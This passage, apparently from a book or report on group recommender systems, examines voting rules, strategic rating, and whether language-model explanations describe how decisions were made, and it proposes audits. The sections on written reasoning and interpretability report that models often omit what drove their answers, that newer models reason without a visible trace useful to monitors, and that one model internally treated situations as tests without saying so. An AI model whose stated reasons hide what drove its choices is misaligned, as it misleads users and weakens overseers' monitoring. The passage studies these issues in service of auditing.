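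The students tended to move their answers towards the other person's, and said they wanted to make agreement easier. This is also false reporting, and openness encourages it. Member 4 might lower the prayer room's rating from 10 to 6 to avoid standing out, especially knowing that the others would see it next to Member 4's name. Named ratings may therefore discourage exaggeration, but they may also discourage the member with the most unusual need from stating it.

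Early ratings also influence honest members through anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. The chapter *Biases in Group Decisions* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of software teams deciding which requirements to implement first. The earlier the system showed members each other's preferences, the more similar the later ratings became and the lower people judged the quality of the decision. The chapter also cites evidence that groups exchange more useful information if members' preferences stay hidden at first. If members 2 and 3 had seen member 1's rating of 9 for the workshop before giving their own, they might have agreed with it too easily.

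The simplest precaution is to show nothing until every rating is in and nobody can change one. This prevents anchoring and stops members from using the totals against each other. Members may still hesitate to exaggerate if they expect the others to see their ratings later. The precaution works less well for groups that decide often, such as a weekly film club, because members can use last week's ratings to predict this week's.

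How much secrecy helps also depends on the rule. Under the additive rule, hiding the totals until the end deprives member 4 of the facts most useful for rating strategically. Under the least-misery rule, hiding them is much less effective, because a member who suspects that the reading room will win can veto it. A group that uses that rule would do better to show who gave an option a rating of 1, provided that its members trust each other enough to accept the exposure. If the exposure would do too much harm, as it might to member 4, the group should choose another rule.

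It is probably best for the co-op to collect the ratings privately by a deadline, then publish the rule and the totals to everyone and show each member only their own ratings. Names should appear only if all five members agreed to that before rating. The members should also decide in advance whether a close result allows a second vote. In a second vote, member 4 would know the totals and could rate the workshop 1 and the reading room 10, and member 5 could rate the workshop 1 and the playroom 10. If both did, the reading room and the playroom would tie at 30, the workshop would drop to 28, and the totals would no longer reflect what the group wants.

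## Checking that the explanation matches how the decision was made

If ordinary software adds up the co-op's ratings, "the workshop had the highest total" is a faithful explanation, meaning that it describes the procedure that produced the decision. Anyone who has the ratings can confirm it in a minute. Checking is harder if the co-op gives its ratings to a chatbot and asks for a recommendation with a reason. The language model writes both, and nothing guarantees that the reason describes how the model reached the recommendation. For example, the model could correctly say that the workshop had the highest total without ever having compared totals.

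### What four models chose and what they wrote

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, compared models' group recommendations with the models' explanations of them. They generated 1,500 groups of four members with random ratings from 0 to 100. A third of the groups rated 25 items, a third 50 and a third 75, so a model handled 100, 200 or 300 ratings at once. Members and items had only code names. For every group, each of four models returned a list of ten items and explained its procedure for someone who knew nothing about recommender systems. The prompt did not specify a rule for choosing the items.

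The models were Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. They had 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even in 2025.

The researchers measured how closely each list resembled the list that a given rule would produce. Their measure, NDCG@10, stands for "normalised discounted cumulative gain" over the first ten places. It works as follows:

1. Give each item a gain that reflects how highly the rule places it.
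2. Divide the gain of the item in place i by log₂(i + 1). The first place counts in full, the second at 63% and the tenth at 29%.
3. Add up the results, and divide by the sum that the rule's own list would get.

A list identical to the rule's own scores 1. With the co-op's totals as gains, a model that ranks the reading room first, then the workshop, the playroom and the prayer room, scores 0.98 against the additive rule despite picking the wrong winner. Even the exact reverse of the additive order scores 0.91. The scores therefore mean little without a baseline, and the study included random lists for comparison. In each cell of the table, the first number is for 25 items and the second for 75.

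| | Additive | Most-pleasure | Approval | Least-misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.67 |
| Mistral | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Gemma | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.58 |
| Phi | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Random list | 0.67 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.43 |

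All four models did better than chance. Llama, Mistral and Phi generally came closest to the additive rule, while Gemma came closest to the most-pleasure rule with 25 and 50 items. Disagreement within the group had little effect. When the researchers compared the 242 most uniform groups with the 236 most divergent ones, only 12 of 48 differences in score exceeded 0.05.

A program then searched the explanations for key phrases and gave each explanation one or more labels. The researchers also labelled 100 of the explanations by hand, and the program's labels agreed well with theirs (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the percentage of explanations with each label, for 25, 50 and 75 items.

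| | Averaging | Similarity of users or items | Diversity | Undefined popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21, 41, 74 | 26, 43, 75 | 15, 13, 6 | 76, 56, 23 |
| Mistral | 67, 86, 78 | 1, 5, 1 | 11, 36, 64 | 25, 10, 22 |
| Gemma | 74, 84, 79 | 5, 1, 1 | 27, 23, 26 | 24, 16, 18 |
| Phi | 97, 99, 94 | 0, 0, 1 | 28, 30, 46 | 2, 1, 6 |

Averaging and adding rank the items in the same order here, so many of these explanations fit the lists reasonably well. Gemma's explanations fit worst. With 25 and 50 items, its lists most closely matched the most-pleasure rule, but about four in five of its explanations described averaging.

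"Undefined popularity" covers phrases such as "well-liked by the group", which give no measure or threshold. With 25 items, three quarters of Llama's explanations contained such a phrase. These phrases fit almost any list, so nobody can show that they are false.

The references to similarity and diversity are harder to interpret. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models combined several procedures as the lists grew, which would partly explain why their choices drifted away from the additive rule. But the models may instead have mentioned these criteria in their explanations without using them to choose items. The study scored lists and explanations separately, so it can't distinguish the two possibilities. The second deserves some weight because the items had only code names, with no genre or style to vary. At most, a "diverse" list could be one that mixed different members' favourites.

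### Named rules and newer models

If the prompt names the rule, the explanation can name it correctly, but the model may still miscalculate. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, the same researchers told four similar small models which of four rules to apply to 1,000 random groups. Phi-4 picked a correct winner in 83% of cases and the other three in 56–73%. Phi-4 was nearly perfect up to 80 ratings, but all four models got worse from about 100 ratings onwards. Accuracy was highest for the most-pleasure rule (82%) and lowest for the least-misery rule (58%).

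In the same study, asking for an explanation raised the accuracy of Phi-4's calculations on groups with 50 items from 57% to 59%, while including three worked examples in the prompt raised it to 85%. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53% of the time when the prompt listed them item by item, but 24% when it listed them member by member. A group could therefore receive a clear, correct description of the least-misery rule along with the wrong winner.

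Current models are much better at this. In Du's tests on tables of ten ratings, they applied named rules without error, though their choices changed on some reruns when the request didn't name a rule. In Du's example with options C and D, the reasons also fit the choices. The two models that picked the highest total cited the combined preference, and the one that picked the highest minimum cited the minimum. Du didn't test whether the reasons were true, so it is unclear how often current models' reasons fit their choices in general.

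### An audit that needs no access to the model

Suppose the co-op's chatbot recommends the workshop because it is "the most popular option". Someone whom all five members trust with the ratings can check this in six steps:

1. **Compute each rule's winner.** A spreadsheet can do this. For the co-op, the additive, least-misery, most-pleasure and approval rules each give a different winner.
2. **Compare the winners with the model's choice.** The workshop fits the additive rule. It also fits a rule that counts first choices.
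3. **Read off the rule in the explanation.** "Most popular" could refer to the highest total, the most first choices or the most ratings above 5. The approval reading would have given the playroom, so only the other two remain.
4. **Rerun the same request.** If the choice changes, no single rule accounts for it.
5. **Change one rating.** The change should make the remaining readings give different winners.
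6. **Name the rule outright.** The model's answer shows whether it can apply that rule.

If a model departs from its usual choice one time in ten, an auditor who reruns the decision five times has a 59% chance of seeing no departure. With twenty reruns, that chance falls to 12%.

For step 5, the auditor could raise member 4's rating of the playroom from 1 to 6. Member 4 still likes the prayer room best, so nobody's first choice changes, but the playroom's total rises to 31.

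| Meaning of "most popular" | Original ratings | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Workshop (30) | Playroom (31, against 30 for the workshop) |
| Most first choices | Workshop (3 members) | Workshop (3 members) |
| Most ratings above 5 | Playroom (4 ratings) | Playroom (5 ratings) |

If the model now recommends the playroom, its behaviour is consistent with deciding by the totals. If it still recommends the workshop, it probably did not decide that way, and the co-op should not tell member 4 that it did. The auditor should run the changed version several times too, since one different answer may be normal variation.

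To help interpret the result, the auditor could also lower member 5's rating of the prayer room from 3 to 2, which doesn't change the winner under any rule. If the recommendation often changes, something other than the ratings is affecting it. Another test, which member 4 would have good reason to want, is to swap the labels "workshop" and "prayer room" and leave all the numbers alone. A model that only combines numbers would then recommend the prayer room, which would now have the total of 30. If the model being tested still recommends the workshop, its associations with the two rooms influenced the choice, and an explanation that mentions only ratings is incomplete.

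Passing step 6 doesn't show that the model used the additive rule the first time. But the co-op can then discard the first answer and adopt the new one. The explanation "we told it to add up the ratings, and the workshop had 30" is true because the co-op gave that instruction, and the spreadsheet confirms the sum.

The audit may also find no rule that fits. An honest explanation would then be something like "The assistant recommended the workshop in 17 of 20 runs, and we could not find a rule that explains this." Few groups would accept a decision on that basis, and those that reject it would be right to choose a rule themselves.

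The auditor sees every rating, which the members may not want. Most of the steps work equally well with invented ratings, because they test how the model behaves. For the real decision, a program could run the steps and report only which rules matched.

### Readers' approval does not show that an explanation is true

Two studies of film recommendations for individuals suggest that the co-op could not replace these checks by asking the members whether the explanation seems right.

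Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used a recommender that finds films by following links, for example from a film someone has watched to its genre and then to another film in that genre. A language model wrote explanations from different amounts of information about the viewer and the system. When it had no information about the viewer's tastes, it invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. Each of 216 participants rated explanations of one of five types on a scale from 1 to 5.

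The participants gave the highest ratings, 3.63 on average, to explanations whose writer had no information about the viewer or the recommender and so could have been accurate about either only by luck. They gave the lowest ratings, 3.12 on average, to short explanations based on the actual path through the links. Fourteen language models also rated the path-based explanations lowest. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor models reliably detect false content.

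Length probably explains part of the result, since the path-based texts averaged about one sentence and people tended to rate longer texts higher. The participants were also judging recommendations computed for other people, which made an invented history harder to notice. Members of a co-op know their own tastes, but to check an explanation they would need to see how the system combined those tastes, and they can't.

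In *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025), 326 students and staff at a French-speaking Belgian university rated film recommendations from a system that describes each viewer as a mixture of five types. Some participants read explanations based on this mixture. Others read explanations that compared the film with ones they had liked, although the system did not use such comparisons. Participants judged the comparisons more transparent than the explanations based on how the system actually worked.

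The differences were small, and even the faithful explanations revealed little of the mechanism, because the instructions for the model-based texts forbade any mention of the types or their weights. The study is therefore weak evidence that people prefer false explanations. It does show that a text can score high on transparency while misdescribing the system, and a method that selects wording by approval would pick such a text.

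### Accounts that make a rule look fair

An explanation can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. "Three of you rated the workshop highest" is true, but, like the majority argument, it does not describe a system that adds up ratings. A better test than checking each sentence is whether a reader of the explanation could predict what the system would do with other ratings.

A dishonest company could also present a fair rule as the explanation for an unfair one. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Aïvodji and colleagues, named this practice and described a program that searches for a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of an unfair system's decisions but scores much better on a chosen measure of fairness. The company can then publish the list to explain its system. On real data sets, the program found lists that matched the unfair system closely. Their follow-up, *Characterizing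 the Risk of Fairwashing* (2021), found that a list fitted to one set of people also worked for others, so a company could reuse the same misleading list to explain later decisions. This makes the practice hard to detect from the decisions alone.

Suppose the co-op's software secretly counts member 1's ratings twice because member 1 pays for the account. The weighted totals are 39 for the workshop, 32 for the reading room, 32 for the playroom and 20 for the prayer room. The workshop also wins with equal weights, so the explanation "the workshop had the highest total" fits both the ratings and the result, and nobody could discover the double counting from this decision.

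Changing one rating can show whether member 1 is counted twice. If member 5's rating of the reading room rises from 5 to 9, the reading room wins 31 to 30 when everyone counts equally, but the workshop still wins 39 to 36 when member 1 counts twice. The members can run this test only if the company lets them submit altered ratings, so a co-op choosing software should ask for that before signing up.

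Even an honest company has a conflict of interest if it explains its decisions to win agreement, because a true account of a divisive choice may win less agreement than a flattering one. The system in *Consensus vs. Dissent* shows how easily reasons can become detached from decisions. It uses a language model to predict how people would rate each rule's outcome and picks the one with the best predicted rating. Waterschoot and colleagues wanted the model to give a reason with each predicted score, but they needed far more training examples than their 890 human ratings. They gave each human score to a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote two or three sentences justifying it. It wrote several justifications for the same score, which brought the total to 5,318 examples.

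This is a reasonable way to train a model to predict scores. But the sentences are not the participants' reasons, because another model wrote them after the participants had chosen their numbers. If a product showed these sentences to a group as "why people find this choice fair", the group would be reading plausible justifications that no participant had given.

Using ordinary software to add up the ratings, and a language model only to word the result, protects privacy and makes the explanation easy to check without relying on anyone's approval. In the co-op, a program can confirm that the explanation names the additive rule and that every number in it appears in the software's record. If explanations are tailored to different members, each version needs the same check.

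### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can leave out whatever determined the answer, so an auditor may not be able to tell from it which rule the model used.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted option, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The co-op could run a similar test by adding "member 1 set up this account" to the prompt. If the choice moves towards member 1's favourite and the reasoning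 never mentions the account, the written reasons are incomplete.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Adding up twenty ratings is easy for such models, and they could do it, or do something quite different, without leaving any trace in the text.

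### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that encode what it is processing at each step. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work inside, try to read activations directly. If the co-op's chatbot had weighed its associations with prayer and left them out of its explanation, their tools might in principle detect it.

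*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other predicts the original numbers from that description alone. Anthropic's researchers trained the two together to make the predictions as accurate as possible, so a description scores well only if it carries information about the activation.

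Researchers used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test although its output did not mention this. In a separate exercise, automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

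These descriptions can be wrong too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. They therefore checked their findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt. An auditor who read "the model is comparing lowest ratings" in a description would need to change a low rating and see whether the choice changed.

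Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, mainly by discarding noisy data. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. An auditor of a group decision would want to know whether the totals appear among those steps before the model names the workshop. Nobody seems to have tried using the lens to check this yet.

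Researchers are still some way from a complete account of how a model reached a particular answer. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has turned from fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team's tools already support some of the company's monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

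The co-op could not use these tools on a commercial chatbot, because the company does not give customers the model's activations. It could use them on a model it runs itself, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models. But few groups of five have the expertise and computing power to do that, and a spreadsheet is enough to add up their twenty ratings.

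## Measuring perceived fairness, agreement and understanding

Even after checking that its explanation of the workshop is true, the co-op may not know whether the explanation helped anyone. Researchers have studied the effects of such explanations mainly through online experiments about restaurants. Participants see an invented group's ratings and the restaurant a system chose for the group, with or without an explanation, and then answer questions.

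### What participants rate and solve

Most of these experiments use the same three statements. Barile, Najafian and colleagues, in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*, asked people to rate them on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree):

- Perceived fairness: "The group recommendation is fair to all group members."
- Perceived consensus: "The group members will agree on the group recommendation."
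- Satisfaction: "The group members will be satisfied with regard to the group recommendation."

To rate the consensus and satisfaction statements, respondents have to predict how other people will react. The answers also tend to rise and fall together. In this experiment, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.71 with fairness and 0.76 with consensus. High scores on all three statements therefore probably reflect one good impression of the decision rather than three separate ones.

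None of these statements shows whether people understood the decision. Researchers can ask about that too, with statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave", but people may misjudge their own understanding. Waterschoot and Tintarev therefore also set three kinds of problem that have right and wrong answers. The co-op could use similar ones to find out whether its members understand the additive rule:

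- Predict the choice. Suppose the members rate two uses for a garden shed, bicycles 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 and tools 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. Someone who understands the rule will answer "tools", which win by 30 to 29. Someone who thinks the system takes a majority vote will answer "bicycles".
- Find the change that alters the choice. Would the workshop have lost if member 1 had rated it 5 instead of 9, or if member 2 had rated the prayer room 10 instead of 2? Member 1's change is the right answer, because it cuts the workshop to 26 points, behind the reading room's 27. Member 2's change only brings the prayer room to 27.
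- Spot an error. If someone claims that the system picked the playroom from the original ratings, is that right? It is not, because the playroom has only 26 points.

A member could repeat "the workshop had the highest total" word for word and still get all three wrong.

The answers also depend on whether they come from outside judges or from members of the group, who have given their own ratings and get the result. All the restaurant experiments used outside judges. Barile and colleagues point out that outsiders may be less biased, since members are influenced by their own preferences. But an outsider asked whether the workshop is fair would probably weigh three happy members against two unhappy ones, while member 4 would be thinking about having nowhere to pray.

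### Early results that mixed the rule with the text

Tran, Atas and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems*, found that the best explanations for fairness, consensus and satisfaction reflected the preferences of all or most members. A 2020 paper by Tran and colleagues describes an experiment in which 135 staff and students at universities in Austria and Vietnam acted as consultants to four friends who had rated three restaurants from 1 to 5.

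| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Total | Rules that choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Least-misery |
| Restaurant B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | Additive, approval, majority |
| Restaurant C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Most-pleasure |

(The majority rule produces a tie between A and B if it counts A's two 2s and two 4s as a 4.)

Each participant read six explanations in random order, one for each rule, and rated statements about each explanation, such as "The explanation convinces you that the group recommendation is fair to group members." Tran and colleagues ranked all the ratings and compared the explanations by average rank, where higher is better. For the one-sentence explanations, the average ranks for fairness were 144 for the additive rule, 136 for approval, 132 for majority, 115 for least-misery and 57 for most-pleasure. The top three did not differ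 significantly, and the most-pleasure explanation did significantly worse than each of the others.

But the top three explanations all justified choosing restaurant B, which three of the four friends rated 4, while the most-pleasure explanation justified restaurant C, which three of them rated 1. Participants may have been scoring the restaurant rather than the explanation. The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it could not show how much the explanations affected the scores.

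### Separating the rule from the text

Barile and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same four friends but made three changes. Participants judged the decision instead of the explanation. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare rules. Some got no explanation, only the table of ratings and the name of the restaurant, while the others read either a one-sentence explanation or a more detailed one. The five rules and these three levels of explanation made 15 versions for 399 participants.

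The choice of rule accounted for roughly 27% of the variation in the fairness answers, 29% for consensus and 34% for satisfaction. The kind of explanation accounted for 0% in all three cases, to the nearest percentage point, and explanations did not help more with some rules than with others.

Participants again scored the most-pleasure rule lowest on every statement. They also judged the least-misery rule fairer than the approval and majority rules, although Tran and colleagues had found its explanation weaker than the explanations for those two rules. Barile and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants compared each explanation with those they had already read, and that being asked about the explanation instead of the decision also affected their answers. The stock claim that nobody "has a real problem with it" may have sounded false in the earlier experiment, because two of the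 friends had given restaurant A a rating of 2. Barile and colleagues' participants judged the choice of restaurant A itself, and it was the only restaurant that nobody had rated 1.

An explanation might matter more when the problem is harder than choosing among three restaurants for four people, so the same researchers ran a second experiment with five people and ten restaurants per group. They created one group for each of the four group configurations. They recruited 388 participants and kept 288, after removing those who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. Each participant judged all four groups under one of six rules, either with or without a one-sentence explanation.

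The explanation again made no significant difference to perceived fairness (p = 0.60), consensus (p = 1.00) or satisfaction (p = 0.64). The nearest result to a significant effect was that explanations may have changed perceived fairness more in some configurations than in others (p = 0.005), but the researchers' threshold was 0.003 because they were testing 15 hypotheses. This would be worth testing again.

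The group's configuration had a large effect on the scores. Participants gave lower scores to decisions for the divergent and minority groups than for the uniform and coalitional ones. The best rule also depended on the configuration. Turn-taking did well in the uniform and coalitional groups, and the additive rule did best in the divergent group. The most-pleasure rule was among the best in the uniform group but clearly the worst in the minority group.

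### Why the best rule depended on the group

Much of the pattern in these results comes from the design of the experiment, so they don't directly show which rule to use. Participants read that the group had already eaten at the rule's first three choices, then judged its fourth. This made it possible to test the turn-taking rule, but it penalised any rule that had chosen the best restaurants early.

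In the coalitional group, for example, the turn-taking and majority rules both recommended a restaurant that the members had rated 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4. The additive rule had already recommended that restaurant for the second visit, so its fourth choice was one rated 2, 4, 5, 4 and 1. It's not surprising that participants preferred the other two rules. But if the group had eaten out only once, all three rules would have recommended the same restaurant, rated 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3.

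The same thing happened in the uniform group, where the turn-taking and most-pleasure rules scored best. Both recommended a restaurant with ratings of 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, which the other four rules had all recommended on the second visit.

The most-pleasure rule failed in the minority group for a simpler reason. It chose a restaurant because one member had rated it 5, even though the other four had rated it 1.

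### Choosing the rule for each group

*Consensus vs. Dissent* also tests a system that picks a rule for each group. Waterschoot and colleagues trained the system's language model on the answers of the 288 earlier participants, then recruited 284 new people to test it. They generated four groups for each configuration, and each person judged one group from each configuration, all under the same condition. Six of the seven conditions each used a fixed rule, and in the seventh the model chose the rule for each group. The table gives the average scores on the scale from −3 to 3.

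| Condition | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least-misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most-pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model ranked first for fairness and consensus and a close second for satisfaction. But its lead over turn-taking was small. For fairness it was 0.21 points, while individual answers typically lay about 1.7 points from the average. Because the researchers tested three measures, they set the significance threshold at 0.017. By that threshold, the seven conditions differed overall in consensus (p = 0.012) but not in perceived fairness (p = 0.068) or satisfaction (p = 0.032).

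Condition and configuration interacted significantly for all three measures (p < 0.001), so the best choice again depended on the group. In coalitional groups, participants judged the model's choices fairer than those of the approval and additive rules. In minority groups, they expected members to be more satisfied with the model's choices than with those of the majority and most-pleasure rules. Waterschoot and colleagues report no significant advantage for the model over the turn-taking rule.

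The next table sets the rules that did well in the 288-person experiment beside the ones that the model chose.

| Configuration | Did best with 288 participants | Did worst | Model's choices for four new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Turn-taking, most-pleasure | No rule did badly | Most-pleasure twice, additive, least-misery |
| Divergent | Additive | Least-misery, on all three measures compared with additive | Additive twice, approval, turn-taking |
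| Coalitional | Turn-taking, majority | Approval, most-pleasure, additive | Additive, turn-taking, least-misery, majority |
| Minority | Additive, but not significantly | Most-pleasure | Additive twice, turn-taking twice |

The two columns agree best for minority groups, where the model never chose the most-pleasure rule. They agree least for coalitional groups, where it chose a different rule each time, including the additive rule that had done poorly. This supports the idea that a system can't pick a rule from the label "coalitional" alone and should look at the options each rule would give the group.

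In this experiment, the model learned to predict how outsiders would judge restaurant choices, and was then tested on outsiders' judgments of its own choices. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how the members of a real group would react, or about decisions such as the co-op's, where the group chooses once.

### Whether explanations improve understanding

An explanation could help people understand a decision without changing their opinion of it. Waterschoot and Tintarev tested this possibility with 271 participants and three rules (additive, least-misery and approval). All the invented groups had a minority configuration, in which the researchers expected the outcome to seem unfair and an explanation to be useful.

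One third of the participants got no explanation. Another third read the one-sentence explanation, and the rest also saw a bar chart of every member's ratings. For the additive rule, the chart included a line marking each restaurant's total and highlighted the restaurant the system recommended.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants practised on six groups. For each one, they guessed the best restaurant, saw the system's choice with any explanation, and then made a final choice of their own.
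2. They rated how well they understood the system.
3. They solved six problems, two of each kind.
4. They rated their understanding again.

Participants solved 72% of the problems on average and rated their understanding at 5.5 out of 7. Neither the sentence nor the chart significantly changed how many problems they solved (p = 0.23) or how they rated their understanding (p = 0.11). The table gives the share of correct answers.

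| | Predict the choice | Find the change | Spot the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

Participants did best with the sentence alone on all three tests, though by only two points when they had to find a change. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed a small benefit. The chart seems to have added nothing and may have distracted people from the sentence.

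Guessing works better on the error questions, which had two possible answers, than on the prediction questions and the questions about changes, which had at least four. A guesser would get about half of the error questions right. After a rough correction for guessing, people without an explanation knew the answer to about 64% of both the prediction and the error questions, but only about 36% of the questions about changes. The questions about changes also took nearly two minutes each, more than twice as long as the others, probably because people had to work out the result again for every option.

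The rule also affected understanding. Participants solved more problems with the least-misery rule than with the approval rule, and felt that they understood the additive rule better than the approval rule. This is probably partly because people have to remember the approval threshold. Waterschoot and Tintarev conclude that designers who want people to understand a system should consider these differences when they choose the rule. If two rules would serve the co-op equally well, it should prefer the one its members can apply themselves.

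People's confidence also fell after they tried the problems. A practitioner who only asks "Do you understand?" straight after an explanation will therefore overestimate how well people understand it.

### Why the explanations made no difference

There are several possible reasons for the results of the three experiments, and the researchers do not conclude that explanations to groups are useless.

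The most important factor is probably that participants could already see every rating. Someone who sees that three friends rated a restaurant 4 has most of what they need to judge it, and "it achieves the highest total rating" adds little. In the experiment on understanding, people without an explanation had also watched the system make six choices, so they could work out the rule for themselves. But the co-op's members rated in private and get only one decision, so the explanation might be the only information they have.

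The decisions may also have been too simple to need explaining. But explanations didn't help more when the number of ratings rose from 12 to 50, and half the answers about changes were wrong, so people had plenty of room to improve. The questions about changes were probably hard because people had to apply the rule several times, not because they hadn't learned it. A calculator that lets people change a rating and see the new result might help more than any written explanation. The co-op could use invented ratings in the calculator to avoid revealing anyone's real ones.

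Waterschoot and Tintarev favour another reason, which psychologists call satisficing. People stop once they understand well enough, even if more information is available. The high scores without an explanation fit this account. In the 288-person experiment, however, people took longer when an explanation accompanied the approval or least-misery rule, and less time when it accompanied the majority rule. This suggests that at least some of them read it, though the researchers don't know whether the extra time reflected better understanding or confusion.

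The groups were invented, the restaurants had no names, and participants did not have to eat at any of them. Barile and colleagues expect that real group members would respond differently from outsiders, and that people may care more about explanations for expensive choices such as holidays.

Each of these reasons leads to a different prediction.

| Possible reason | What should happen if it is right | Evidence from these experiments |
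|---|---|---|
| Ratings already visible | Explanations help people who can't see the ratings | None, because all participants saw them |
| Decisions too simple | Explanations help with more people and options | Mostly against: no benefit with 50 ratings either |
| People stop at "good enough" | People report relying on the ratings and ignoring the text | Indirect: high scores without an explanation. Waterschoot and Tintarev propose asking people what they used |
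| Invented groups, low stakes | Explanations matter more to members, especially those who lost, and in costly decisions | None, because all judges were outsiders and all decisions were about restaurants |
| Benefit too small to detect | A larger experiment finds a small gain from a sentence | Weakly in favour: the sentence scored highest on all three tests |

Several of these could be true at once. Even so, the findings mean that someone who publishes a full table of ratings can't count on an added sentence about the rule to make outsiders see the decision as fairer.

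### A test plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether its explanations help the groups that use its software. It could run the following test:

1. Choose two rules and three messages: no explanation, the rule, and the rule with the totals. Assign each group at random to one of the six combinations. Every member of a group should get the same one, and no group should see a second, because people will compare them.
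2. Show people only what the finished product will show them. If members will rate in private, they should do so in the test.
3. Include several groups of each configuration, and record which option each rule gives them. If both rules choose the same option and the message is the same, any difference in the scores is due to chance.
4. Ask about the decision with the three standard statements. Ask about the explanation separately.
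5. Set all three kinds of problem, and ask people how well they understand the decision both before and after. Report each kind separately, since a single average would hide how hard people find it to work out what would change the result.
6. Report the answers of winners and losers separately. A winner could be anyone who got their first choice.

The last step matters because the average rating can rise while the losers become less satisfied. Suppose that, without an explanation, members 1, 2 and 3 each rate their satisfaction with the workshop at 2, and members 4 and 5 rate theirs at −1, for an average of 0.8. An explanation that congratulates the majority raises the winners' ratings to 3 and lowers the losers' to −2. The average rises to 1.0, so from the average alone the company would conclude the explanation had worked.

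The test needs many participants. Barile and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 378 for 15 versions, and Waterschoot and Tintarev needed 257 for nine, just to detect medium-sized effects. Members of a real group also influence one another, so five of them provide less evidence than five strangers. A company with few users would do better to keep one rule and compare two messages than to test all six combinations with too few people.

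Replacing the participants with a language model can produce very inaccurate ratings. Before Waterschoot and colleagues trained it on human answers, a small Llama model gave decisions an average fairness score of 1.82, compared with 0.55 from people. Its scores also varied far less than people's did. The larger models they tested without this training, up to 235 billion parameters, also matched people's answers less closely than the trained models did. Even a model that imitates outsiders well has lost nothing through the decision, so its ratings may differ from those of group members who have.

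Nor does a high fairness score make a decision fair. Tran and colleagues' 2020 experiment includes a clear example. The most-pleasure rule sent the four friends to restaurant C, which Alex rated 5 and the others rated 1. In one version, the explanation added that this choice supported Alex, whom earlier decisions had treated less favourably. Participants rated this version significantly fairer than the one without the extra sentence, although the ratings and the restaurant were the same. (A promise to favour the losers next time had no such effect.)

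If Alex really had lost out before, the sentence gives a good reason for the choice. But the participants had no record of earlier dinners, so a made-up history would presumably have worked just as well. A company that picks its explanations by their fairness scores should first check each one against its records. It should also publish figures that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the lowest rating the chosen option received and how often each member has got their first choice.

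## Explaining decisions to people who must live with them

In the restaurant experiments, people judged dinners for invented groups. Fewer studies asked people about decisions that applied to them, such as which snacks they took home or whether they had to mop the floor. Other studies asked people to deliberate about a real system. In these settings too, stating the rule had little effect by itself, but showing people what others received changed some of their minds, in both directions.

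### Doing the chores that a program assigned

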